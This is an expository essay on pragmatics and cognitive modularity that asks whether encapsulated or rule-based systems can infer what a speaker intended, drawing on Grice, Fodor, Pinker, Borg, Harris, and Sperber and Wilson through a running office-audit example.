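# Can modular, rule-based systems work out what someone intended?

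## What it takes to recover an intention, and what "modular" and "rule-based" mean

Most instructions leave out most of what the speaker wants, and the listener has to supply the rest. Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from the meaning of a sentence to what the speaker meant by it. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what sort of system could do this, and in particular whether a program could do it by applying fixed rules to a limited store of information.

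Suppose a manager tells an assistant, "Clear out the old reports before Friday's audit." "Clear out" can mean getting rid of things or just getting them out of the way, so the assistant might delete the reports or move them to an archive. Other facts might show which the manager meant. If the firm has to keep its reports for seven years, the manager presumably doesn't want five-year-old ones destroyed. The purpose of the audit might also matter. Auditors checking the accounts will want the old reports as evidence, and deleting them two days earlier would look suspicious, but auditors checking that the firm isn't hoarding customers' personal data would object to the archive. Or the manager might have written in an email last week that the scans were complete and the paper copies could go. None of these facts has anything to do with the words "clear out", and it would be hard to list in advance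 all the facts that could matter.

### What the sentence means and what the speaker means

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard description of the gap between what someone's words mean and what they want. In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) objected that the causal theories of his day explained only the standard meaning of a sign, and not what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which "may well diverge from the standard meaning". Roughly, on his account, a person means something by an utterance if she intends it to have some effect on an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of that intention to help bring the effect about. He compared a policeman who stops a car by standing in its way with one who stops it by waving. Standing in the way works even if the driver has no idea what the policeman wants, but waving works only if the driver understands that the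 policeman wants the car to stop, so only the wave means anything in Grice's sense.

With a command, the intended effect is an action by the listener. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, Grice refined this in 1968, proposing that someone who says "Close the door" intends the listener to form the intention of closing it. On this account, understanding an instruction consists of recovering an intention. The intended meaning is what the speaker wants the listener to understand or do, as opposed to what the words say by convention. "Could you close the door?" is by convention a question, and a listener who answers "Yes" and stays seated has understood the sentence but not what the speaker wanted.

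Grice used the word "implicature" for something a speaker communicates without saying it. If one person says she is low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner, his reply implicates that the station is open, as far as he knows. He can cancel the implicature without contradicting himself by adding that he doesn't know whether the station is open. Similarly, the manager's phrase "before Friday's audit" suggests that the audit is the reason for the clearing, but she could go on, "That's nothing to do with the auditors, I just want the space by then," and the assistant would have to work out her intention again.

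Grice also held that if a speaker wants one effect only because it will lead to another, the second effect is not part of what she meant. So the manager's hope of getting through the audit without trouble is not, strictly, part of what she meant. But that hope is some of the best evidence about which of the two readings she had in mind, so an assistant who knows nothing about audits is poorly placed to understand her.

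Others disagree with Grice about how much depends on rules of language and how much on reasoning about the speaker. Ernie LePore and Matthew Stone argued in 2015 that rules govern most of what he attributed to reasoning, while François Recanati argued in 2010 that such reasoning plays an even larger role than people generally recognise. The dispute matters for rule-based systems because a program could in principle store every inference that turns out to be a rule of English. It matters less for the audit, because the assistant couldn't work out from any rule of English what the auditors are coming to look at.

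Until the 1970s, linguists mostly assumed that a hearer who knows the language only has to decode the message, as Elder (2024) recounts in *Pragmatic Inference*. But speakers leave much unsaid, partly because speaking is slow compared with thinking. Elder quotes Stephen Levinson's phrase "inference is cheap, articulation is expensive". Elder also cautions that what the speaker intended, what the sentence would license and what the hearer concludes are separate things, and that nobody can observe the speaker's intention directly. A simple picture of "recovering" an intention hides these difficulties. Some researchers who study recorded conversation go further and treat meaning as something that people settle between them as they talk. The manager may never have thought about whether to delete or archive. In that case her instruction is underspecified, meaning that it fits several courses of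 action even with all the available context, and the sensible thing is to ask her.

### Abduction

If the manager did have something in mind, the assistant might work it out by deduction, induction or abduction. Deduction would guarantee the conclusion. If every report from before 2019 is due for deletion, and this one dates from 2017, then this one is due for deletion. Induction would rely only on observed frequencies. If nine out of ten times this manager has said "clear out" and meant "archive", she probably means it now. In abduction, the assistant would look for the best explanation of why she said this, in these words, just before an audit.

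In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), Tim and Harry have had a row that ended their friendship, and then someone sees them jogging together. The best explanation is that they have made up. If we then learn that they are former business partners who still have money matters to discuss, that conclusion no longer looks safe, although every earlier fact is still true. New information can undermine an abductive conclusion in this way, whereas a valid deduction stays valid however many premises one adds. Elder points out that hearers also work from partial evidence, and that new information can override their conclusions. Several writers on pragmatics accordingly treat understanding an utterance as finding the best explanation of why the speaker produced it in that context. If they are right, people mostly do this without noticing.

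The word "abduction" has an older sense, which causes some confusion. Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who introduced the term, used it to mean coming up with a hypothesis that would make a surprising fact unsurprising. Douven (2025), in *Supplement to Abduction*, notes that Peirce's writings on the subject never mention a *best* explanation, which is central to the modern sense. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abduction in language models, combine the two senses as stages, first generating candidate explanations and then selecting among them.

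Both stages can fail. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected that the best available explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot", since the true one may be one that nobody thought of. Perhaps the old reports are in boxes in the meeting room, and the manager wants them moved before the auditors sit down. An assistant who has considered only deleting and archiving the reports will be wrong, however carefully they choose between the two.

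For the selecting stage there is a simple probabilistic form. Take each candidate intention, ask how plausible it was before the speaker opened her mouth, and multiply that by how well it predicts the words she used. The candidate with the highest score wins. In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

P(intention | words) ∝ P(words | intention) × P(intention)

The last term is the prior, the one before it is the likelihood, and "∝" means "is proportional to". Frank and Goodman (2012) used a formula of this form to model how people bet on which of several objects a speaker's word refers to.

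To illustrate with invented numbers for the audit, suppose the assistant starts out thinking deletion and archiving equally likely, at 0.5 each. A manager who wants deletion would say "clear out" four times in ten, while one who wants archiving would say it only twice in ten, because "archive" or "file" would come to mind more readily. Deletion scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and archiving 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, so deletion is twice as likely. Then the assistant remembers an email in which the legal department asked everyone to keep all reports until a tax inquiry ends. The priors shift to 0.1 for deletion and 0.9 for archiving, while the likelihood of each manager saying "clear out" stays the same. The scores become 0.04 and 0.18, so archiving is now more than four times as likely as deletion.

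The multiplication is trivial, and all the difficulty is in choosing the numbers and the list of candidates. Probability theory provides a way to calculate new probabilities from existing ones, but not a way to get the first ones. Those can depend on nearly anything. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, write that the interpretation of an utterance can vary almost infinitely, depending on who is speaking, where, and what people have said before.

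Philosophers also dispute whether Bayes' rule captures abduction, since the rule has no term for explanation. Peter Lipton proposed reconciling the two by letting explanatory considerations guide the choice of priors. People's judgements also fit the rule imperfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach in which participants departed from strict Bayesian values because of explanatory considerations, and those who gave explanation more weight tended to be more accurate. It is safer to treat the formula as a convenient model of the inference than as a description of what goes on in the assistant's head.

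### Three properties under one label

"Modular, rule-based" covers three properties that can vary independently: what information a system can access, what form its inferences take, and where those inferences came from.

A module is a specialised component of a mind or program that handles one kind of input in its own way. The philosopher Jerry Fodor listed nine typical features of modules in his 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*, and he considered encapsulation the most important. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines an encapsulated system as one that can draw only on its input and the information it stores itself. The usual illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines still look unequal after the viewer measures them, because her visual system has no access to her knowledge that they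 are equal.

Later writers broadened the term. *Modularity in Cognition* (Barrett and Kurzban, 2006) defines modules by functional specialisation and doesn't require them to be encapsulated. Peter Carruthers allows a module to use some outside information, but not all of it. An objection to modules in Fodor's sense may therefore not apply to theirs at all, and in a good deal of argument about whether the mind is "modular", the two sides have meant different things by the word.

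Encapsulation is also relative to a larger whole. Any system, including a person, can use only its input and its memory. The visual system is encapsulated because the person it belongs to knows things that it can't use. Similarly, a program that handles the manager's files is encapsulated with respect to her firm if the decisive email is on the firm's mail server and the program can't read it.

A rule-based system makes inferences by following explicit symbolic rules, such as "if a report is more than seven years old and no legal hold applies, delete it". A learned system gets its behaviour from numerical parameters fitted to data. "Rule-based" describes the form of the inferences, regardless of where the rules came from. People usually write the rules and training usually sets the parameters, but a program can extract explicit rules from examples, and an engineer can set numerical weights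 by hand. The rules also need not be deductive. Textbooks state abduction as a rule: given some evidence and a set of candidate explanations, infer the one that explains the evidence best. That rule is hard to program because nobody has a precise and agreed account of "best".

These properties can mix, as they do in the spelling corrector of Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), which recovers a very simple intention, the word a typist meant to type. It uses the same formula as above, multiplying how common a candidate word is by how likely the particular typing error is. The formula is explicit, but the probabilities came from data. A corrector that is given only the mistyped word is also as encapsulated as anything in Fodor. Given "acress", it can weigh "actress" against "across" by their frequency, but it can't use the fact that the sentence is about the theatre.

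The table compares it with three other kinds of program. An expert system applies if-then rules supplied by specialists to facts that a user enters. A theorem prover uses rules of logic to derive conclusions from stored statements. The one in the table has an open knowledge base, so any statement on any subject can serve as a premise. A language model is trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues.

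| System | Information it can use | Form of its inferences | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling corrector | Encapsulated: the mistyped word, plus its own statistics | An explicit formula with fitted probabilities | Formula written by hand, probabilities learned |
| Expert system | Encapsulated: the facts entered, plus its own rules | Explicit rules | Written by hand |
| Theorem prover with an open knowledge base | Open: any stored statement | Explicit rules | Written by hand |
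| Language model | Open to anything in its input or its training, closed to records that nobody supplies | Fitted parameters | Learned |

An argument against one of these properties does not necessarily apply to the others. The objection that an encapsulated system will miss last week's email applies to the expert system and the spelling corrector, but not to the theorem prover, even though it uses explicit rules. The objection that people could never write down everything a listener needs to know applies to the theorem prover but not to the language model. Concern about the time it takes to search everything that might be relevant applies to any system with open access, regardless of who or what produced its inferences. Someone trying to prove that "modular, rule-based systems" cannot recover intentions therefore has to identify which property prevents it, and someone defending language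 models has to identify which of the properties the models lack.

If the assistant is a program, the manager is its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts and whose instructions it follows. She could try to remove the guesswork by giving it a formal specification, which is a goal or constraint stated so exactly that a machine can check whether it is met. An example is "By 9 a.m. on Friday, the reports folder contains no file dated before 2019." The program can meet this specification by deleting the files, archiving them or changing their dates.

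AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their principals intend. A system can do that only if it, or the people who build it, can work out the intention from words that leave most of it unsaid. If no system can infer intentions reliably, developers have to use formal specifications instead. A machine can check whether a specification is met, but a system can meet it while doing something nobody wanted.

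## The argument that an encapsulated system cannot recover what a speaker meant

Jerry Fodor, the leading defender of modules, also gave the classic argument that a system with a restricted store of information couldn't work out what the manager wants. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he argued that perception is largely modular but that thinking probably isn't. He returned to the subject in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), where he attacked the psychologist Steven Pinker's *How the Mind Works*. Neither book is mainly about conversation, but understanding the manager means forming a belief about what she wants, and Fodor's argument covers how beliefs are formed in general.

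### Modules and the rest of the mind

In *Semantics and Pragmatics in a Modular Mind*, McCourt (2021) explains how Fodor divides the mind into three kinds of component. Transducers, such as the cells of the retina, convert physical stimulation into signals. Input systems turn those signals into a description of the surroundings. Central systems use the descriptions to determine what to believe and what to do. Fodor holds that the input systems, but not the central systems, are modules.

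Fodor lists nine features of a module. It handles one kind of input, runs whether or not the person wants it to, and works fast. The rest of the mind has little access to its intermediate steps. It is encapsulated, and its output is "shallow", meaning fairly simple. It has its own fixed circuitry in the brain, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops in children at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order. Hearing one's own language shows several of these features. A person can't choose to hear it as noise, recognises the words almost instantly, and has no idea how she does it.

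Fodor didn't offer the features as a definition, and he thought a system could be more or less modular. But McCourt counts about 22 pages on encapsulation in the book and only about four on speed. A module need not be fast, but it must be encapsulated, because encapsulation separates perceiving from thinking. Encapsulation also helps to explain the speed, since a system that never uses a person's beliefs spends no time searching them.

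Fodor counted parts of language processing among the input systems, including the recognition of speech sounds and the parsing of grammar. Interpreting a whole utterance differs from these because it ends in a belief about the speaker. McCourt gives the example of the baseball commentator Dennis Eckersley, who says of a batter, "He's a pair of shoes." Regular viewers understand that the batter struck out without swinging and was no more useful than an empty pair of shoes. To understand this, they need to know the rules of baseball, what has just happened on the field and how Eckersley talks, none of which is part of the meaning of "shoes."

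### Isotropy and the frame problem

Fodor claimed that central systems are isotropic, meaning that any belief may be relevant to any other. He also called them "Quinean", after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, because how well supported a belief is depends on properties of the whole belief system. Wilson (2004) explains in *What Computations (Still, Still) Can't Do* that Fodor reached both claims largely by analogy with the way scientists confirm theories.

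Pinker's reply to Fodor, *So How Does the Mind Work?*, illustrates the scientific case well. Someone's definition of art might depend on whether every human culture has made art. That might depend on how long ago people began making it, which depends on the radiocarbon dating of cave paintings. So a discovery about radioactive decay could change a definition of art, even though physics textbooks don't mention art.

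Sensitivity to the whole is harder to picture than isotropy. Fodor's examples are simplicity and conservatism, the second being a reluctance to change one's beliefs without good reason. Suppose it occurs to the assistant that the manager is destroying evidence of fraud. This would explain her words very well, especially the part about doing it before the audit. But the assistant will probably reject the idea, because accepting it would mean reconsidering her honesty, the judgement of the colleagues who trust her, and the clean result of last year's audit. None of those beliefs rules out fraud on its own, but together with everything else the assistant believes, they make it seem unlikely. In terms of Bayes' rule, the idea has a low prior, and no short list of facts determines how low.

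Fodor thought this was a problem for computation in general. In his view, a program applies rules to symbols according to their form, and form is local because a sentence has the same syntax wherever it appears. But the importance of a thought depends on its context. The thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, for example, upsets a plan to sail to Chicago but makes no difference to a plan to drive there. Pinker finds this unconvincing, because even the simplest trip-planning program would check the wind before sailing and skip the check before driving. Pinker is right about the wind, since any programmer could foresee that sailors need it. The audit is a better case for Fodor, because a programmer is much less likely to foresee a tax inquiry, a set of scans and a shortage of space in the meeting room.

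Fodor calls the resulting difficulty the frame problem. Researchers in artificial intelligence first used the name for the narrower problem of telling a program which facts an action leaves unchanged without listing them all. Fodor's version concerns how anyone reaches a conclusion in a finite time when any of their beliefs might be relevant and they can't safely exclude any beforehand. A computer might not take long to check the beliefs one by one, but facts often matter only in combination. The legal department's email, for instance, matters only if the tax inquiry is still going on. Someone with 100,000 beliefs (an invented number) has about 5 billion pairs of beliefs and more than 160 trillion sets of three.

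Modules avoid the problem by ignoring nearly everything, but Fodor saw no comparable way for central systems to avoid it. In 1983 he wrote that cognitive science had made almost no progress on central systems, perhaps because they aren't modular, and that good arguments against modularity were therefore bad news. By 2000 his advice on abduction, as Pinker quotes it, was to "do nothing" until someone had a good idea.

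### The argument step by step

Applied to speakers, Fodor's argument runs as follows.

1. To recover a speaker's intention, a listener has to find the best explanation of why she said what she said. That is abduction.
2. Any belief may turn out to bear on which explanation is best.
3. An encapsulated system can draw only on its input and its own restricted store of information.
4. So an encapsulated system cannot recover speakers' intentions in general.

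The first premise looks right for the audit, where "clear out" fits two quite different actions. It is less obvious for instructions in a fixed form. If the manager ticks a box marked "Delete" on an office form, the assistant seems to need only the convention. Even then, she might have ticked the wrong box, and an assistant who suspects this must again explain her behaviour. Philosophers who give the rules of language a large role don't dispute the point about ambiguity. Harris notes in *Semantics without semantic content* that two of them, Ernie LePore and Matthew Stone, grant that choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous expression typically takes reasoning about the speaker's mind.

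The second premise is that any belief may matter, not that they all do. Only a handful of facts bear on what the manager wants, and the assistant can safely ignore the rest. But it is hard to say beforehand which facts will matter. Suppose a programmer gives a filing program the retention rules, the purpose of the audit and the manager's recent emails. That would cover the cases so far. Then a pipe bursts above the storeroom, and "clear out the old reports" means that somebody should carry them somewhere dry. The programmer can add burst pipes to the list, and there will be another case after that. Such cases are easy to invent, but they may be rare. If a fixed store covered 99 per cent of what managers ask for, the program might be good enough for the manager even though the premise would still be true.

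The third premise is true by definition, so the only way around it is to put the relevant fact into the system's input, and something must then choose which facts to put in. Fodor made a similar point against the idea that the whole mind consists of modules. He argued that some mechanism must decide which inputs go to which module, and that this mechanism must be less modular than the ones it feeds. Wilson answers that this shows only that some parts of a mind are less modular than others, not that any part is entirely non-modular. In the office example, a crude filter that forwards every message containing the word "reports" would catch the legal department's email but miss one saying "the tax people have asked us not to throw anything away".

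The conclusion follows, but it is weaker than it sounds. "In general" means across the whole range of things that people say, so an encapsulated system could still be right most of the time. People also fail when they lack the crucial fact. An assistant who never received the email, for example, would delete the reports in good faith. The argument shows that an encapsulated system will get some cases wrong that a listener with wider access could get right, but it doesn't show how many.

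### What a language module could still deliver

A module that can't recover intentions might still recover literal meaning. In *Minimal Semantics*, the philosopher Emma Borg (2004) defended the view that we grasp the literal meaning of a sentence using a module, and she used Fodor's argument to work out what literal meaning must then be like. Such a module can't consult the speaker's intentions, because reasoning about intentions may draw on anything. So, Borg concluded, it must be able to get from the words and grammar alone to a complete content, something that is true or false. In a passage from her 2012 book that Pinder quotes, she describes this, crudely, as "word reading" rather than "mindreading".

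The difficulty is that many sentences don't seem to have a complete content without context. "Paula can't continue" leaves out what she can't continue. Borg answers that the sentence literally means only that there is something Paula can't continue. For "That is red", Borg holds that the hearer can think of the object as the thing the speaker is referring to with "that", without being able to pick it out.

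The linguist Stephen Pulman reviewed the book for Times Higher Education and found these answers hard to believe. On Borg's reading, "Paula can't continue" is always true, since there are always things that Paula can't continue, such as being 32. In *Minimal Semantics and Word Sense Disambiguation*, Gasparri (2014) raises a different problem, about words with two unrelated meanings. A hearer who doesn't know which kind of "bank" a speaker means doesn't yet have a single literal content, and people often use what they know about the situation to decide which meaning is intended.

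Pulman's more basic objection was that modularity doesn't require any of this. A module could compute an incomplete meaning, which he called a "primal sketch", a term from vision research, and pass it to a general reasoner to finish. If so, Borg's conclusion needs the further premise that whatever a language module produces must already be true or false, and Fodor's account of modules doesn't imply that.

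Harris has built a detailed theory on the division of labour that Pulman had in mind. On the standard approach, the meaning of "He smokes" in a given context is the proposition that a particular man smokes. On Harris's approach the module never gets as far as a particular man. Its output is a constraint, which one can write roughly as a set of propositions:

⟦He smokes⟧ = { p : for some male x, p is the proposition that x smokes }

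The double brackets stand for the meaning of the sentence, and the right-hand side reads "all propositions p such that p says of some male that he smokes". A competent listener who knew nothing about the speaker or the occasion could know only this much about what the speaker is literally saying. Central cognition then uses this constraint and any other information it has to infer which of those propositions the speaker had in mind. In the audit example, the module's output would be something like "she is telling you to do something that counts as clearing out the old reports", which both deleting and archiving would satisfy.

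Harris describes the module's output as evidence that the rest of the mind can overrule. When the baseball player Yogi Berra says that Texas has "a lot of electrical votes", the hearer's module produces the interpretation that he is talking about electrical votes. The hearer realises that this can't be right, notices how similar "electrical" and "electoral" sound, and works out that Berra meant electoral votes.

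To show that the module is encapsulated, Harris borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Dean Pettit. Neuroscientists trick a man into believing that a brain disorder makes him misunderstand nouns like "mud." Pettit argues that if someone then says, "Let's have mud for lunch," the man will still hear a suggestion about mud, even though he no longer trusts that impression. Harris compares this to the Müller-Lyer illusion. He also points out that linguists with opposite theories of how word meanings combine understand each other perfectly well, although at least one of them must be wrong about how their own understanding works.

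These considerations fall short of proof. McCourt reviewed the experiments and concludes that the data neither support nor falsify the hypothesis that processing literal meaning is encapsulated. But whether it is encapsulated makes little difference to recovering intentions. Borg, Pulman and Harris disagree about how much the module can do, but all three place the final inference about what the speaker meant outside it. A program built along Harris's lines would therefore still need a general reasoner, which would face the frame problem.

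### Replies to Fodor

Pinker's main reply is that Fodor credits ordinary people with the powers of science. Thousands of scientists, working over centuries with instruments, journals and mathematics, discovered connections that no single person would have found. A person makes a common-sense inference alone, in a few seconds, and often gets it wrong. Fodor had anticipated the objection and answered, in a passage Pinker quotes, that it seemed "wildly implausible" that human cognition changed radically a few hundred years ago. Pinker calls this a non sequitur because he is comparing one mind with a whole scientific community, not modern minds with those of 1600.

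Pinker's argument is the stronger one in that exchange, but it works better against one half of Fodor's claim than the other. The assistant almost certainly doesn't find the interpretation that best fits everything they believe, and nobody needs them to, so everyday thinking may be only roughly sensitive to all of a person's beliefs. Isotropy doesn't depend on the analogy with science in the same way. One person with no instruments can see in a few seconds that an email about taxes bears on what "clear out" means.

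A natural way to deal with isotropy is to use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work, so the assistant might do whatever the manager meant last time. Fodor replied that choosing the right heuristic is often itself a problem of abduction. Suppose he can't tell whether to invest in potato futures, and Jones advises him to buy. He can now follow the rule "do what Jones says", but whether that is wise depends on what he believes about Jones, and this question, like the original one, might depend on anything.

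Pinker objects that this assumes people choose reliably, when they buy shares because a brother-in-law recommended them or a stranger on the telephone sounded confident. If people get by on fallible cues, a theory of the mind doesn't have to explain more reliable judgment than that. The objection has some force for conversation too, since people do misunderstand instructions. But an office would be hard to run if colleagues understood each other no better than amateurs pick shares. How reliable listeners are is a factual question that neither Fodor's nor Pinker's argument settles.

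Pinker also describes a kind of computation that he thinks Fodor overlooked. In a constraint satisfaction network, each node stands for a possible state of affairs and has a value for how likely it is. The nodes are linked so that raising the value of one raises the values of those that fit with it and lowers the values of those that conflict with it. The network starts from the available evidence and adjusts the values until they settle. Pinker's example is a line drawing of a cube that can be seen in two ways. Each corner is ambiguous by itself, but interpretations of the corners that belong to the same cube support one another, so the network settles on one cube.

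A network for the audit might have nodes for "she wants them deleted", "she wants them archived" and "the firm must keep all reports". The legal department's email would raise the third, which would lower the first and raise the second. Each step is local, yet the result depends on the whole network, which is what Fodor said couldn't happen. But the email has this effect only if the duty to keep reports is already linked to the manager's wishes. Such links must be supplied to the system or learned by it. Pinker allows that they might be innate, learned or deduced, and he concedes that current models have numerous shortcomings. He claims only that Fodor hasn't shown that such models must fail.

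Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, agrees with Pinker about science but defends a mind made up largely or entirely of modules. Like Fodor, he thinks a processor that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would face a hopeless number of combinations, so he proposes limiting the search. To decide whether to believe that buffaloes are dangerous, a person doesn't have to check the statement against every belief she has. She can call up what she believes about buffaloes and about harmless things, and see whether they conflict. This works if memory is organised by content, so that thinking of buffaloes directly brings up beliefs about them. For interpreting speakers, he adopts a stopping rule from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who assign the job to a special comprehension module. The module starts with the interpretation that comes to mind most easily and stops as soon as it finds one that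 is relevant enough.

Limiting a system's search can achieve much of what limiting its access would, while leaving no belief permanently out of reach. An assistant who thinks about the reports will probably remember the email telling everyone to keep them. The burst pipe is harder to recall, because a belief about plumbing has little in common with the words of the instruction, and the assistant has to think of the storeroom first. The stopping rule may also end the search before the assistant remembers the email, if "delete them" comes to mind first and seems good enough. Fodor's point about Jones also applies here, since what counts as "relevant enough" depends on what is at stake, and deleting tax records calls for more thought than moving some boxes. Carruthers says he is only sketching a direction for research, and that a full solution would require a worked-out computational model of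 the human mind.

Wilson doubts that Fodor has described a clear problem, complaining that Fodor never explains what makes a mental process "global". People's beliefs may be simple and conservative as a whole, but it doesn't follow that any step in forming them drew on all of them. The assistant's refusal to believe in the fraud, for example, protects a great many of their beliefs, but it might come only from a strong habit of trusting her. Wilson also compares the frame problem with the philosophical problem of induction. No one has an agreed justification for inferring the future from the past, yet people and machines do it all the time. People and working programs evidently cope with the frame problem too, and Wilson suggests studying the improvised methods they use.

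Fodor had already answered a similar complaint from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In a 1991 passage that Wilson quotes, he says he never thought a psychology of central processes was impossible in principle, only that "key ideas are missing". So the disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. Pinker, Carruthers and Wilson describe ways a computational system might find the relevant facts quickly enough, and Fodor says nobody has shown that these methods amount to human understanding. None of the replies refutes the four-step argument against a strictly encapsulated system, but they do undermine the further claim that no computational system could take that system's place.

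### Fodor on neural networks

Fodor didn't think that neural networks could solve this problem. Pinker reports that he called connectionism, the attempt to explain the mind with such networks, "simply hopeless", for a reason he and Zenon Pylyshyn had given in a 1988 paper. The popular networks of the time represented a thought as a collection of active features, without any grammar to relate them. "The auditors want the firm to keep the reports" and "the firm wants the auditors to keep the reports" have the same features, so a network that represents only the features can't distinguish them. Pinker agrees with Fodor about those networks, but points out that researchers had already built hybrids that combine grammatical structure with the quick retrieval that networks are good at.

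Even if this objection about structure is sound, it doesn't show that networks are bad at finding what is relevant, which is the concern of the frame problem. A network might confuse who wants what and still be very good at retrieving the right facts, or the other way round. The objection was also to particular designs, and today's language models are neural networks of a much later design and are vastly larger.

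Fodor's argument about encapsulation applies only in part to a language model. A model that isn't given the legal department's email is in the same position as the filing program. If the email is in its input, the third premise no longer gives a reason to expect failure. Fodor's worry about choosing heuristics also changes. It assumes a reasoner who has to work out case by case which rule of thumb to trust, whereas training has already fixed a model's parameters, and with them how it will weigh one fact against another, before the manager types anything. The model may still miss the email among ten thousand others or give it too little weight, and it would take experiments to find out whether it does.

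## Whether people have a module for understanding speakers

People generally grasp what a colleague means almost as soon as she finishes speaking. They somehow get past the frame problem, at least well enough to work together, so their minds are evidence about what sort of design can recover intentions. Fodor assigned this job to central cognition. Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson (not the Wilson who criticised Fodor) agreed with him in the 1980s, but in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading* (2002) they argued that people have a module specifically for comprehension. They placed it within a larger module for mind-reading, the everyday ability to tell what others believe, want and intend, which psychologists also call "theory of mind".

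### The comprehension procedure

On one common account of mind-reading, an observer works out why someone is doing something by asking which effects that person could have foreseen and wanted. If a manager is wheeling a trolley of reports towards the shredder, her aim is easy to guess. Sperber and Wilson argue that this method fails for speech. A speaker wants the hearer to recognise her intention, and the hearer can't start from that effect without already knowing the intention. The hearer can't easily list the likely meanings in advance, because people can say far more than they can do, and they often say things nobody expected. Two-year-olds also take part in conversation, although they fail standard tests of whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs.

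The argument about unexpected meanings is weaker for instructions than for speech in general. An instruction is a request for action, and an assistant can do only a limited number of things with a shelf of old reports. Ordinary guesswork about what the manager would want done might get the assistant close to what the manager meant.

A special module would be worth having if utterances followed some regularity that other actions don't. Gaze is a simple case. Someone whose eyes point towards a cat usually sees the cat, so an infant could have a device that goes straight from the direction of a person's gaze to what she sees, without reasoning about eyes or minds. For utterances, Sperber and Wilson think the regularity is relevance. They define an input as more relevant to a person the more it improves her beliefs and plans and the less effort it takes to process. In *Modularity and Relevance*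 (2005), Sperber gives the example of a patient, for whom "You have flu" is more relevant than "You are ill" because she can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than a statement that gives the positions in the alphabet of the letters F, L and U, which would tell her the same thing but take more work to understand.

Anyone who addresses another person is asking for attention. The hearer can therefore presume that the utterance is worth attending to, and that it is as relevant as the speaker is able and willing to make it. According to Sperber and Wilson, this presumption justifies the procedure that Carruthers borrowed from them, which has two steps:

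1. Test possible interpretations in order of accessibility, starting with the one that comes to mind most easily.
2. Stop at the first one that meets your expectations of relevance.

The first step makes sense because a speaker who wants attention has reason to make herself easy to understand, so an interpretation is a little more likely to be right if it comes to mind first. The second makes sense because a competent speaker won't leave the hearer to choose between two satisfactory interpretations. If she could see that the wrong one would come to mind first, she would use other words. The hearer may still misunderstand her, but Sperber and Wilson claim that no rational hearer could do better.

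In their example, Mary says, "John is a soldier!" If Peter has just asked her whether John will follow their instructions and defend their department on a university committee, the ideas of duty and loyalty are already active in his mind. He concludes that John is a loyal team member and stops before considering whether John is in the army. If Peter has asked what John does for a living, the same procedure leads him to the literal meaning.

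In the audit example, suppose the manager and the assistant have spent the week complaining that there is nowhere for the auditors to sit. When the manager says, "Clear out the old reports before Friday's audit," the assistant thinks first of moving the boxes out of the meeting room. This explains why she mentioned the audit and settles what to do next, so the assistant stops there and never considers deleting the reports. Now suppose they have just come from a training session on customers' personal data. Deletion comes to mind first, and the same two steps lead the assistant to shred the reports. In a third version, deletion comes to mind first, but the assistant knows that the manager wrote the firm's rule about keeping reports for seven years. An interpretation has to fit what the hearer knows about the speaker, so the assistant rejects this one and moves on to archiving.

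In these examples, the interpretation depends mostly on the order of accessibility, which the procedure takes as given. That order depends on whatever the assistant has recently seen, heard and thought about. It plays roughly the same role as the priors in Bayes' rule, and it is just as hard to specify.

### Whether it is still a module

A procedure that depends so heavily on recent experience doesn't look encapsulated. Sperber and Wilson acknowledge that they use "module" more loosely than Fodor, for any autonomous mechanism that specialises in one domain or task. Vaccargiu (2024), in *Pragmatics and modularity*, traces this looser sense to evolutionary psychology and separates three current meanings of the word: a specialised body of knowledge, a specialised procedure, and a distinct part of the brain. He thinks Sperber and Wilson are mainly proposing a specialised procedure. It is specialised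 because it makes sense only for communication. For example, a woman tying her shoes gives onlookers no reason to presume that watching her will be worthwhile.

Mazzarella (2016), in *Pragmatics, modularity and epistemic vigilance*, accepts that Fodor's notion of a module hardly fits the understanding of speakers. She follows the linguist Robyn Carston in treating encapsulation as a matter of degree, strict in the senses and weaker further from them, as modules exchange more of their results.

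Sperber still holds that modules are encapsulated. He can't think of a plausible mental device that has everything a person knows as its database, and he thinks only the mind as a whole is unencapsulated.

The disagreement with Fodor is therefore partly about the word "module". Fodor denied that an encapsulated system interprets speakers, and Mazzarella agrees but still calls the system that interprets them a module. Everyone involved accepts that an email about taxes can change what "clear out" means. The substantive disagreement is about how the email does this. Fodor thought something had to select the relevant facts, and that nobody knew how it could. Sperber thinks no single device has to select them.

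His explanation has a slow part and a fast part. In the slow part, modules can produce further modules over a lifetime. A rat that falls ill after eating a food develops a lasting aversion to it, so one innate learning mechanism may produce a separate small mechanism for each food the rat learns to avoid. Reading is too recent for a module for it to have evolved, but learning to read makes part of the brain's object-recognition system specialise in letters and words. Similarly, an assistant who has worked for one manager for years might have acquired something like a module for understanding her.

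Modules compete for energy from moment to moment. Fodor held that a module runs whenever it receives suitable input, but Sperber argues that it also needs enough energy to finish its work. He imagines giving a lecture in London and failing, until near the end, to recognise his Paris dentist in the second row. In an experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half the participants were so busy monitoring basketball passes on a screen that they missed a gorilla walking into the middle of the game and thumping its chest. A module gets more energy if other active modules are sending it material or could use its results. Sperber doubts that the brain calculates which thoughts are worth having. He suggests that rough physical signs of effort and effect steer thinking, much as the body regulates the blood supply to a muscle without representing how much effort the muscle is making.

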